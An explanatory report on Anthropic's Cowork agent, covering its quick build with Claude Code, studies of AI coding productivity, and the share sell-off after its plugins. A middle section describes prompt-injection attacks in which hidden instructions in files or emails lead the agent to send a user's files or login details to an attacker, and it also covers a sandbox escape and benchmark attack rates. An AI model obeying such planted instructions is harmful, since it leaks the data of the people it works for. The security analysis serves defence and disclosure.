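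One of the prototypes came from Barry, whose team wrote the data-warehouse instructions that grew into skills. The prototype ran inside the Claude desktop app and was for people who did not want to write code. Rieseberg said it looked a lot like what Cowork does today.

The team planned from the start to build Cowork on Claude Code and never considered rebuilding that part. Rieseberg compared this to making a website with React, an existing code library for building interfaces. Cowork could also use Anthropic's existing connectors, browser extension and desktop app.

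The Decoder supposed that the week and a half mainly meant work on the front end, the part of the app that users see. This may be too narrow, because the app also had to start the virtual machine and share the user's folder with it. But some of that code could have come from the prototypes, and Rieseberg did not list what was new.

According to The Decoder, Rieseberg mentioned the earlier prototypes at the time of the launch, so his remarks in March were consistent with his original account. Many people who repeated the ten-day figure left out this qualification.

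### What the statements support

Who wrote Cowork's code is a separate question from how long the final build took, how long the whole development took, and how much human labour Claude saved. Reports of the launch tended to combine claims about these questions. VentureBeat, for example, discussed the week-and-a-half build and Claude Code's authorship as parts of one story about AI building AI.

The evidence about who wrote Cowork's code is fairly good. Cherny was in a position to know, and Rieseberg's description of the work agrees with his. But both men work for Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, and an outsider cannot easily check what they said. Willison inspected the installed app and learned much about its design, but he could not tell from it who wrote each line.

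The ten-day figure for the final build is also believable, since Rieseberg gave about the same number in January, March and April. By the end, the team had an incomplete first version, which Cherny called "early and raw".

Cowork's development took longer than the ten days, as Rieseberg has said. A fair count would also include at least some of the work on the prototypes and Claude Code.

Cherny's and Rieseberg's statements are not enough to calculate how much labour Claude saved. That would require knowing how many people worked on Cowork, for how many hours, and how long they would have taken without Claude. Neither gave these numbers, and there seems to be no independent count of the code or the hours. The number of days is a poor substitute, because ten days of work by four people is much less labour than ten days by forty, and Rieseberg's bargaining for the weekend suggests that these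 were not ordinary working days.

He gave no estimate of the labour involved, but he did describe how much faster prototypes in general have become. He told Turck that he would once have answered a good idea by saying the team could start on it next month and would need three weeks. Now he can offer to send something in ten minutes. That is an enormous saving if typical, but a prototype for colleagues needs much less work than a product for paying customers. The lack of a labour figure also matters outside Anthropic, because investors soon inferred that software had become cheap to copy.

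Some people went further and saw Cowork as AI improving itself. Axios described the tool in its headline as writing itself, although Claude Code wrote it. Simon Smith, an executive at the health marketing company Klick Health, asked on X whether everyone could agree that this was "at least somewhat of a recursive improvement loop". This view has some support, since Rieseberg used Cowork to get bugs fixed and said that Anthropic also trains its models on Cowork "a little bit". But most of what Claude Code wrote for Cowork was software around the model, and a better interface can make a model more useful without making it more intelligent.

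### Twice the code changes, with less human review

Two studies from 2026 measured how programmers' output changes when AI writes much of their code. Both cover Claude Code and other tools, but not Cowork.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main code.

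The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They found that output rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Some of the increase shared by all developers may also have come from AI, for example through better models, so the true effect could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

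Developers gained only about 12% when they first adopted AI, and more as they kept using it. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, where the effect could not be distinguished from zero. If the same pattern holds at Anthropic, Cowork was a favourable case, because the team was adding a new product to fairly recent code.

Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to handle. The company turned to automated reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

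The extra output did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, though that measure misses slower problems, such as code that is hard to maintain. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

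### More code than releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows work beyond the pull request toward a finished product, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compares what the two did afterward.

They studied three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents such as Claude Code that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on a task. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for use.

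| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step from writing code to releasing software. Agents that work alongside the developer, the category that includes Claude Code, increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers attribute this to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a product for launch.

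Demirer and colleagues express the dependence on people as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If code (C) and human effort (H) carry equal weight at some stage of the work, the standard equation for output (Y) is Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). When C and H both start at 1, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

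The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The study does not cover software that companies make for their own staff, and it can measure quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

In September 2026, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counted 16.46 million public commits on GitHub credited to an AI tool, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Claude Code accounted for 87% of them. The paper cautions that the increase does not show how much more usable software people made.

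Cowork did reach users quickly, but it was also a product Anthropic chose to release. Rieseberg told Turck in April that the company easily had a hundred other prototypes, none ready to show to users. He thought the hard part now was choosing between competing ideas and combining the best ones, because people still did most of that work. This is close to what Demirer and colleagues found, although Rieseberg was much more optimistic about how easy everything else had become.

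### How much of Anthropic's code Claude writes

Before Claude Code's first release in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. In September, it wrote more than 90% of code contributions, according to the amended prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, published on 2 November 2026 and reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

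Claude's share of merged code can rise without people writing any less. Anthropic says that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all handwritten, would now merge 800. If Claude wrote 80% of those, the engineer would still write 160 by hand, more than before. Engineers may well be writing much less by hand than this, but the percentage alone cannot show it.

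The prospectus also reports that between July and September, the average amount of code per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The rise from eight to 45 may partly reflect a difference in what Anthropic measured, since a few engineers running many agents can raise an average without changing what a typical engineer does. Both figures also measure the volume of code, which grew far more than any other measure in the study by Demirer and colleagues. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, and developers were making about twice as many pull requests as before.

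In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That is much lower than Claude's share of the code.

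## Hidden instructions in files and web pages

The virtual machine kept Claude away from most of the user's Mac, but prompt injection works through the access the user has granted. Suppose a bookkeeper connects a folder of invoices and asks Cowork to add them up. One invoice comes from a stranger, who has hidden an instruction in it for any AI that reads the file. If Claude obeys, it acts with the bookkeeper's permissions, and the bookkeeper may not notice because the total may still be correct.

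Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, read material that outsiders can write, and send data out. An attacker who wants to steal files needs all three. If a chatbot reads a hostile web page but has no access to private files, there is little to steal, and if an agent can't send data out, the attacker can't receive what it finds.

Cowork had the whole combination at launch. The connected folder held the private files. Untrusted text could arrive in a download, a web page or an email, and data could leave through approved websites, connectors or the browser. When Tech Brew's reviewer asked Claude to sort more than 10,000 emails, anyone who knew the reviewer's address could have sent one containing hidden instructions.

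Blocking outbound data would prevent theft but not every other kind of harm. An injection could still make Claude alter a figure, leave an awkward clause out of a contract summary or delete a file.

### Why Claude can't just ignore them

When a bookkeeper asks Claude to process a stranger's invoice, Claude receives the request and the invoice in the same stream of text. Developers can mark where the invoice begins and ends and train the model to give the marked text less authority. But the model still has to infer from the wording whether a sentence is an instruction and who it came from, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

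Databases once had a similar problem because customers could type commands into the box for their name. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never treats a name as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation between their instructions and the files or web pages they read.

A rule against following instructions in files would not help much, because office documents are full of legitimate ones. Someone who asks Claude to prepare a contract bid wants it to follow the length and format directions in the buyer's file. Skills are also files that Claude is supposed to obey. People were already sharing them online in January, and The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* advised against downloading them from untrusted sources.

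Anthropic therefore tries to catch hostile text before it affects the agent. When Claude fetches a web page, the tool summarises the page first, partly to reduce the risk of injection, according to Boris Cherny. Cowork can also have a small, fast model inspect what a tool returns before Claude reads it. Anthropic prefers to check at this stage, despite the delay, because a successful theft may look like an ordinary, authorised request in the log.

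Even an approved connector that works as its maker intended can deliver unsafe content, such as a malicious email. Anthropic also expects problems with Cowork's memory feature. If a hidden instruction gets into Claude's stored notes, Claude will read it again at the start of each new session.

### The user's share of the work

In its launch post, Anthropic warned of prompt injections. It said it had built sophisticated defences against them, but that securing an agent's actions was "still an active area of development in the industry". On its help page, it told users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files such as financial documents, to allow the Chrome extension and any extra internet access only for sites they trusted, and to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

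On launch day, Willison wrote that he did not think it was fair to expect "regular non-programmer users" to follow this last piece of advice. To notice a suspicious action, a user has to know what a normal one looks like, and in Willison's own test Claude began by running a line of Linux code. Users would also have to be watching, although Anthropic had suggested that they start a job and step away. The Decoder went further and argued that ordinary people can at least learn to spot phishing emails but have no way to defend themselves against hidden instructions.

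The Decoder's version is too strong. A user can copy only the files a job needs into a new folder and leave the email connector off. These steps require no technical knowledge and reduce what an attacker could steal.

The advice about financial documents is just as easy to understand, but following it strictly would mean giving up some of the work Anthropic was selling Cowork for. One of the launch post's three examples was an expenses spreadsheet, and the company tested Cowork on finance work and on managing a mortgage.

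Anthropic's engineers came close to Willison's position in May 2026, when they argued for firm limits that do not depend on the user's judgement.

An internal exercise from February shows that people at an AI company can be fooled too. An Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step was to send login details to an outside address. The colleague ran it. When the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the details 24 times.

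The instruction in this attack came from the user, whose wishes Claude is meant to follow, and not from a line hidden in an invoice. Anthropic said a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same, and concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped the theft.

### The findings of January and July 2026

On 14 January, two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker. According to The Decoder, the attack worked on both Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model, and Opus 4.5, its most capable at the time.

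The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a related flaw in Claude's ordinary chat in October 2025, before Cowork existed. PromptArmor alleged that Anthropic had acknowledged that flaw but never fixed it.

The Decoder asked whether building Cowork in a week and a half had left enough time for security. Haste is at most part of the explanation, since the weakness existed before the product did. But if PromptArmor's allegation is right, Anthropic knew of a weakness that affected Cowork when it released the product to people who could not be expected to protect themselves.

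Anthropic described its repair in May 2026 but did not say when it had made it. The company had added a check inside the virtual machine on traffic to Anthropic's servers. The virtual machine had worked as intended, but the network filter that Anthropic wrote had failed. Anthropic had thought of the sites on its approved list as safe destinations, and now thinks of each entry as permission to do anything that the site allows.

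In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed a separate flaw that let Cowork escape its virtual machine on a Mac and reach the user's other files, and Anthropic "partially mitigated" it, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* puts the number of exposed users at around 500,000. This figure counts users whose files an attacker could have reached, not users who lost files.

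Anthropic rejected another July report, about the Windows version. According to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026), the company did not consider the problem a security issue because an attacker would already have to be running code on the user's computer. That is a reasonable reply about break-ins, but it is less reassuring to a company's security team, whose monitoring software cannot see what an intruder does inside the virtual machine.

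### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan. When attackers could make 100 adaptive attempts, changing their approach in response to earlier failures, they succeeded around 5–6% of the time.

Much of that rise could come from repeated attempts alone. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The reported figure is lower, perhaps because every attempt failed on some of the test cases.

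Attack success also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat compared figures Anthropic published in February for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

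Cowork can work on files and browse the web. A user who only wants a folder sorted probably faces a much lower risk from hidden instructions than one who lets Claude browse.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described that model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.

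The accompanying *System Card* (2026) is more cautious. It rates Opus 5.5 as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but says the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 has improved too.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a source outside Anthropic, gives an attack success rate of 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. The margin of error is 4.2 percentage points. Opus 5 had the same result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 7.6%, too close to Claude Fable 5.2's to tell them apart, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did clearly better at 2.4%. The average for the 21 models first tested was 34.9%.

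PromptArmor built the test from GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products, and counted how often the attacker achieved a goal such as stealing data or installing ransomware. The margins of error suggest about 200 runs per model, so Fable 5.2's 10.0% represents about 20 successful attacks.

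The two benchmarks use different tasks and attacks, and PromptArmor set out to find attacks that work on the best models, so the results don't show that Claude became 100 times easier to attack between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.2. PromptArmor also sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a commercial reason to show that they succeed. It tested the models outside Cowork, so an attack that succeeded in its tests might still fail against Cowork's network limits.

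Still, PromptArmor's tasks resemble office work, so its figure is hard to dismiss. The Decoder's claim in January that nobody had even significantly limited the impact of prompt injection now looks too pessimistic, given the gap between the best and worst models. But an agent that fails against one attack in ten, or even one in a thousand, is not safe to leave unsupervised with anything an attacker might want.

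### A small rate and many users

An attacker can send the same document to many people at almost no cost. If it reached 500,000 Cowork users and worked on 0.1% of them, 500 people would lose files, and at 10%, 50,000 would. This is only an illustration, since many recipients would never give the document to Claude, and Anthropic might notice the attack and block it.

The calculation also assumes that an attack's chance of success is independent for each user, which makes Cowork look safer than it is. Its users share a small number of models and much the same safeguards, so a document that works on one person's Claude has a good chance of working on another's. An attacker could buy a subscription, test many versions in private and send out only the best. The average success rate can be low even if a few attacks work most of the time.

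*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher asked Claude Code to summarise a web page and got it to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed. The test did not involve Cowork, and 80% was the highest success rate, but an attacker would naturally use the most successful version of the attack.

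Willison credited Anthropic with being honest in its launch warning. He wrote that the company can keep filtering out attacks but cannot guarantee that nobody will find one that gets through. Anthropic agrees that protection in the model will never be fully effective, so it also limits what Claude can reach. In Cowork, those limits depend largely on which folders and accounts the user connects.

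## The plugins of 30 January and the fall in software shares

On Friday 30 January 2026, eighteen days after launching Cowork, Anthropic released plugins that adapted it to particular jobs, such as legal or sales work. The following Tuesday, investors in Europe and North America sold shares in legal publishers, data companies and software makers. The sector had already had a bad January, but its sharpest fall came that day.

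### Software shares before the plugins

Shares in some of the largest software companies had been falling for more than a year. Salesforce, whose software keeps track of a company's customers, peaked in December 2024. ServiceNow, which makes software for personnel and IT departments, peaked a month later. By early February 2026, Salesforce had fallen 48% from its peak and ServiceNow 57%, according to Bloomberg (2026).

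On 13 January, the day after Cowork came out, Salesforce, Workday and Atlassian each fell at least 4%. Barron's' *Worries Deepen for Software Stocks* (2026) linked the slide to a general fear that AI coding tools would erode the advantages these companies had built up over competitors. A Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *'No Reasons To Own'* (2026) said Cowork's launch had revived fears for software firms, in a week when Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, lost 16% and Adobe and Salesforce each lost more than 11%. Semafor's *Claude's new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) stated as fact that Cowork had pushed the shares down. It put the sector's loss for the year at 15%, but that figure counts from the start of January, so some of the loss may have come before Cowork's release.

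The sector's worst day of the month, 29 January, followed company results unrelated to Anthropic. Microsoft's shares fell 10% after it reported record spending on AI and slower growth in its cloud business. The fall wiped out $357 billion of market value, the second-largest one-day loss for any company, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026). ServiceNow fell 10% and the German software maker SAP fell 15% after they also reported disappointing results.

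The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF, a fund of software shares that reporters often use to measure the sector, dropped 5.4% that Thursday, which left it about 22% below its recent high. A fall of 20% or more is usually called a bear market, the term CNBC used in its headline *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear*. The fund lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, Reinicke, Easton and Ren reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market*.

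### The eleven plugins

A plugin is a package that can contain skills, connectors, subagents and slash commands. A slash command is a short instruction, such as "/triage-nda", that the user types to start a set routine. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* gives the example of a sales team. Its plugin could connect Claude to the team's customer database, describe how the company sells, and add commands for researching possible customers and following up on calls. The team would set this up once, and Claude would use it whenever it was relevant.

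Anthropic released 11 plugins that it said its own staff had built and used. Seven were for specific departments: sales, finance, legal, marketing, customer support, product management and data analysis. The other four were for biology research, managing tasks and calendars, searching across a company's tools and documents, and making new plugins.

The plugins did not require a new model. Every part of a plugin is a file, so users could read and edit it themselves or ask Claude to change it. Anthropic made the 11 plugins open source and offered plugin support as a research preview to everyone with a paid Claude plan. At first, Cowork saved plugins only on the user's computer, but Anthropic said better tools for sharing and managing them across an organisation would follow within weeks.

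Scott White, Anthropic's head of enterprise product, said in Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) that Claude was changing from a helpful assistant into "a full collaborator" to which people could delegate entire projects. But Anthropic had billed the plugins as a fairly minor update, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (2026). Ford and Reinicke noted in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (2026) that the announcement of the legal tool was four paragraphs long.

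### What the legal plugin could do

The legal plugin was for in-house legal teams, who handle their company's contracts. Anthropic's product page for the plugin, *Legal*, describes two main commands.

The first, "/review-contract", has Claude compare a contract clause by clause with the company's playbook, a document setting out which terms the company accepts. Claude marks clauses green, yellow or red and suggests changes to the wording. For example, if the playbook rules out unlimited liability and a supplier's contract includes it, Claude should flag the clause and propose a replacement, which a lawyer can then accept or rewrite.

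The second, "/triage-nda", sorts incoming non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which companies promise to keep each other's information secret. Claude marks each one for standard approval, for a lawyer to look at, or for full review. The plugin could also check the status of agreements with suppliers, prepare briefings and draft standard replies. Anthropic said on its website that licensed attorneys should review all of the plugin's output.

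The legal plugin did not do legal research. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* stressed this because finding relevant cases and statutes is the core of the legal businesses of Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, and RELX, which owns LexisNexis. The plugin did overlap with newer products. *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* (Marchese, 2026) pointed to Thomson Reuters' software for automating routine legal work, which the company was counting on for growth.

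People who had run corporate legal departments disagreed about how useful the plugin was. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026), Mark Allen of the property website Zillow said legal teams could save money by building on a Claude subscription their company already had. He said some existing legal products were little more than "glorified prompts". Sheena Ferrari, who had managed legal operations at Snap and Zendesk, doubted the saving because she would have to hire someone to set the plugin up properly. She also thought specialist vendors had more and better connections to other software.

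Jenn McCarron, who formerly ran legal operations at Netflix, thought sorting non-disclosure agreements was ahead of what most large companies were doing, although other vendors already sold it. But she thought Cowork made individual employees more productive without giving a whole department a shared system. McCarron had since co-founded a contracts company, so she had a commercial interest in the distinction.

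Startups such as Harvey and Legora were already selling AI tools to lawyers, but Morningstar considered the plugin the first direct move into legal technology by a major model developer.

### Tuesday 3 February

There was no comparable fall on Monday 2 February. The wider US market rose on good factory data, though the software fund slipped again.

The heavy selling began in London on Tuesday morning, before American markets opened. RELX fell 14%, putting it on course for its biggest one-day drop since 1988, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher of legal and professional information, fell about 13%. Four London companies lost between 6% and 12%: the credit-data company Experian, the accounting software maker Sage, the education publisher Pearson and London Stock Exchange Group, which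 sells financial data as well as running the exchange.

Thomson Reuters shares had their worst day on record. The online legal service LegalZoom fell 19.7% and the financial data company FactSet 10.5%. Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell by similar amounts, although legal work provided 45% of operating profit at Thomson Reuters and only 10–13% at the other two, according to Morningstar.

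The selling spread to companies with no legal products. Edwards (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Tech stocks go into free fall as it dawns on traders*, that Salesforce closed down 6.85% and ServiceNow 6.97%. Intuit fell nearly 11%. Shares in investment firms that lend to or own software companies also fell, with Ares, KKR and TPG each down more than 10% at some point in the day.

A group of American software shares tracked by Goldman Sachs fell 6%, its biggest one-day decline since April 2025. The iShares fund fell 4.6%, less than it had fallen on 29 January, the day before the plugins came out. The S&P 500, which covers large American companies in all industries, fell 0.84%.

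Several of the companies that covered the fall had a commercial interest in it. Thomson Reuters owns the Reuters news agency, and Bloomberg competes with Thomson Reuters and London Stock Exchange Group. Morningstar's analysts called the three legal publishers' shares significantly undervalued, and Morningstar's own shares fell 9%.

### Wednesday to Friday

Shares in Indian outsourcing firms fell a day later. They had been among the Indian market's biggest gainers on Tuesday, after India announced a trade deal with the United States. On Wednesday the Nifty IT index, which tracks ten of these firms, was down 6.3% early in the session, according to Kumar M and Tandon (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI plug-ins shake India’s staffing-intensive IT sector; stocks dive 6%*. The firms assign large teams of employees to clients' projects, and investors worried that clients would need fewer people.

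The Indian index fell 5.8% in its worst session in nearly six years, according to *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption* (Lee and Salve, 2026), a CNBC report updated after the Indian market closed. Infosys lost 7.3% and Tata Consultancy Services 7%. In Japan, the IT services company TIS fell almost 16%.

Most of the software shares that fell furthest on Tuesday regained part of their losses on Wednesday but stayed below where they had started the week, according to Zahn's *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (2026).

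On Thursday 5 February, shares in legal publishers and data companies rose in Europe, with London Stock Exchange Group up 5.8%, RELX 2.9% and Wolters Kluwer 2%. American software makers fell further, with ServiceNow down 7.6%, Microsoft 5% and Salesforce 4.7%. Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters that this was the seventh losing session in a row for American software and data shares. Thomson Reuters fell 5.6% even though it raised its dividend and its quarterly results roughly matched analysts' expectations.

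Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, the same day and advertised its ability to do financial research. FactSet fell 10% after the release, and the credit-rating companies S&P Global and Moody's also dropped sharply. Nolan attributed these falls to the new model. Because investors were by then reacting to both the model and the plugins, the share price moves at the end of the week are a poorer guide to the plugins' effect than Tuesday's.

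On Friday, the iShares fund recovered part of the 12% it had lost in four sessions as bargain hunters bought shares. But India's Nifty IT index fell another 1.5%, for a weekly loss of 6.4%, and Infosys ended the week down 8.2%, according to Rediff's *Worst Week In 4 Months* (2026). Thomson Reuters' Toronto shares fell 20% over the week, their largest weekly loss ever. The software makers HubSpot, Atlassian and Zscaler each lost more than 16%.

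### Thomson Reuters, down 16% or 18%

Some reports have Thomson Reuters falling 16% on 3 February and others 18%. The figures probably come from different times of day.

Thomson Reuters shares had closed at $109.03 on the Nasdaq the day before. RTTNews' *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide 18%* reported them at $90.29 during Tuesday's trading, a fall of 17.19% rather than the 18% in its headline. Just before noon New York time, Marchese reported that they were down more than 17% in Toronto.

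Reuters reported that Thomson Reuters shares fell "nearly 18%", in an article that quotes closing prices for many other companies. But the article also described Thomson Reuters as "on track for" a record daily loss, so the reporters seem to have written that passage before trading ended. Morningstar later put the day's fall at 16%.

The lower figure is therefore better for the whole day's fall, and the higher one describes a point near the day's low. At the Nasdaq price the difference is about two dollars a share. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* confuses the two when it reports that an 18% fall led to the lowest close since June 2021. Reuters had said only that the shares were heading for such a close.

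### Adding up the losses

Estimates of the total loss ranged from $285 billion to $2 trillion. They are mostly compatible because they cover different shares and dates. The $2 trillion figure caused the most confusion. Edwards (2026), in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull*, described it as one week's loss, but the JPMorgan note he quoted measured it from the sector's peak.

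| Loss in market value | Shares counted | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | Software, financial services and asset management companies | Tuesday 3 February | Reinicke and colleagues, for Bloomberg |
| $611 billion | 164 software, financial services and asset management companies | Week of 2–6 February | Bloomberg |
| $830 billion | S&P 500 software and services index | Six sessions, 28 January to 4 February | Reuters, cited by ITPro |
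| About $1 trillion | S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January to 5 February | Singh and Ahmed, for Reuters |
| Almost $1 trillion | Companies in the iShares software fund | Seven days, reported on the morning of 5 February | Ford and Reinicke, for Bloomberg |
| About $2 trillion | Software companies | From the peak, within the previous 12 months | JPMorgan, quoted by Edwards |

Of these figures, only the $285 billion covers the Tuesday after the plugins. Edwards' "$300 billion" for the same session looks like a rounded version of it. The $285 billion includes lenders and fund managers as well as software, so it is too broad to measure the fall in software alone. Bloomberg's $611 billion covers the same three sectors over the whole week, after Friday's recovery.

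ITPro describes the $830 billion as one week's loss but also mentions six straight days of falls. Singh and Ahmed counted Thursday 5 February as the seventh, so the six must have run from Wednesday 28 January to Wednesday 4 February. Thursday's 4.6% drop in the index brought the total loss to about $1 trillion.

Both totals therefore start two days before Anthropic released the plugins, and both include Microsoft's fall of 29 January. Microsoft's loss of $357 billion is about 43% of the $830 billion and more than a third of the $1 trillion. A headline blaming the plugins for a trillion-dollar loss would overstate their effect, because investors had lost much of that sum before the release.

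Ford and Reinicke's similar figure of "almost $1 trillion" is for the companies in the iShares fund. The two groups overlap heavily, since both include Microsoft and other large American software makers, so adding the figures would count many of the same losses twice.

JPMorgan's $2 trillion was a 34% fall, which implies that software companies had been worth about $5.9 trillion at their peak. They apparently did not lose it all in one week, since Information Age reported that the S&P 500 software and services index fell only about 8% in the week of the sell-off. Information Age also put the index about 25% below its October 2025 peak after a partial recovery, so JPMorgan probably counted a somewhat different group of companies or measured to a lower point.

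## Whether Cowork caused the fall, and how shares moved afterwards

Most of the companies whose shares fell in early February 2026 sell software as a service (SaaS), meaning customers subscribe to a program and use it over the internet. Many charge a fee for each employee with a login, known as per-seat pricing. Jeffrey Favuzza, a strategist at the investment firm Jefferies, named the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI.

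Investors feared that agents such as Cowork would reduce the number of employees who need software logins, and that companies would use AI to write their own software instead of buying it.

### Fewer paid seats

The argument about seats goes like this:

1. An agent does work that employees used to do inside a specialised program, such as updating customer records.
2. Fewer employees need to open the program, because the company employs fewer people or because they give their instructions to the agent.
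3. The company pays for fewer seats when it renews its contract.
4. The vendor's revenue falls, even if its program still holds all the records and handles as much work as before.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Information Age that investors saw Cowork as a direct threat to Salesforce, Workday and ServiceNow because those companies "rely on ongoing human interaction with their platforms".

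Suppose, for example, that a company has 1,000 salespeople and pays $100 a month for each seat, or $1.2 million a year. If agents take over most of the record-keeping and only 700 people still need to log in, the vendor would earn $840,000 a year, 30% less. To make up the difference, it would have to raise the price to about $143 a month per seat, just when the customer has found that it can manage with fewer seats.

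The vendor could charge for the agent's work instead. It has lost $30,000 a month, so at 10 cents per action it needs 300,000 actions a month to restore its revenue. But an extra seat costs a vendor almost nothing to provide, while an AI model costs money every time it runs. If each action costs the vendor 4 cents, it keeps 6 cents and needs 500,000 actions a month to restore its profit.

*The Headless Firm* (2026), a paper on how AI changes what companies buy and make, argues that this running cost gives vendors a reason to charge by use instead of by seat. Constellation Research's *SaaS death knell storyline illogical, but margin compression is here* rejects the idea that software is dying but predicts lower profit margins for vendors.

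### Companies writing their own software

The Week's *Anthropic* summarises The Economist's account of the other fear, that AI would let companies "create much of the software they need themselves". One company had already reported doing so. In December 2025, Lee Robinson of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, wrote that his company had stopped paying for Sanity, a program for managing web pages, and built a replacement that saved tens of thousands of dollars. Sanity's spokesman replied that its product had features that Cursor's version could not easily copy, such as helping people work together.

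Cursor is an unusual customer because its business is writing software. Fortune (2026) argued on 10 February that a company that makes widgets does not want to build and run its own core business software, even if AI does most of the work, because that would still take too much money and engineering time.

In *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS*, Kahn (2026) put the question to economists. Lorenz Ekerdt of Stony Brook University said that companies had been handing more of their secondary work to specialists for most of the past century, and he did not expect AI to reverse that. He thought niche software would become more common, but that existing vendors would probably make it because they already have the security rules and code reviews that other companies would have to create.

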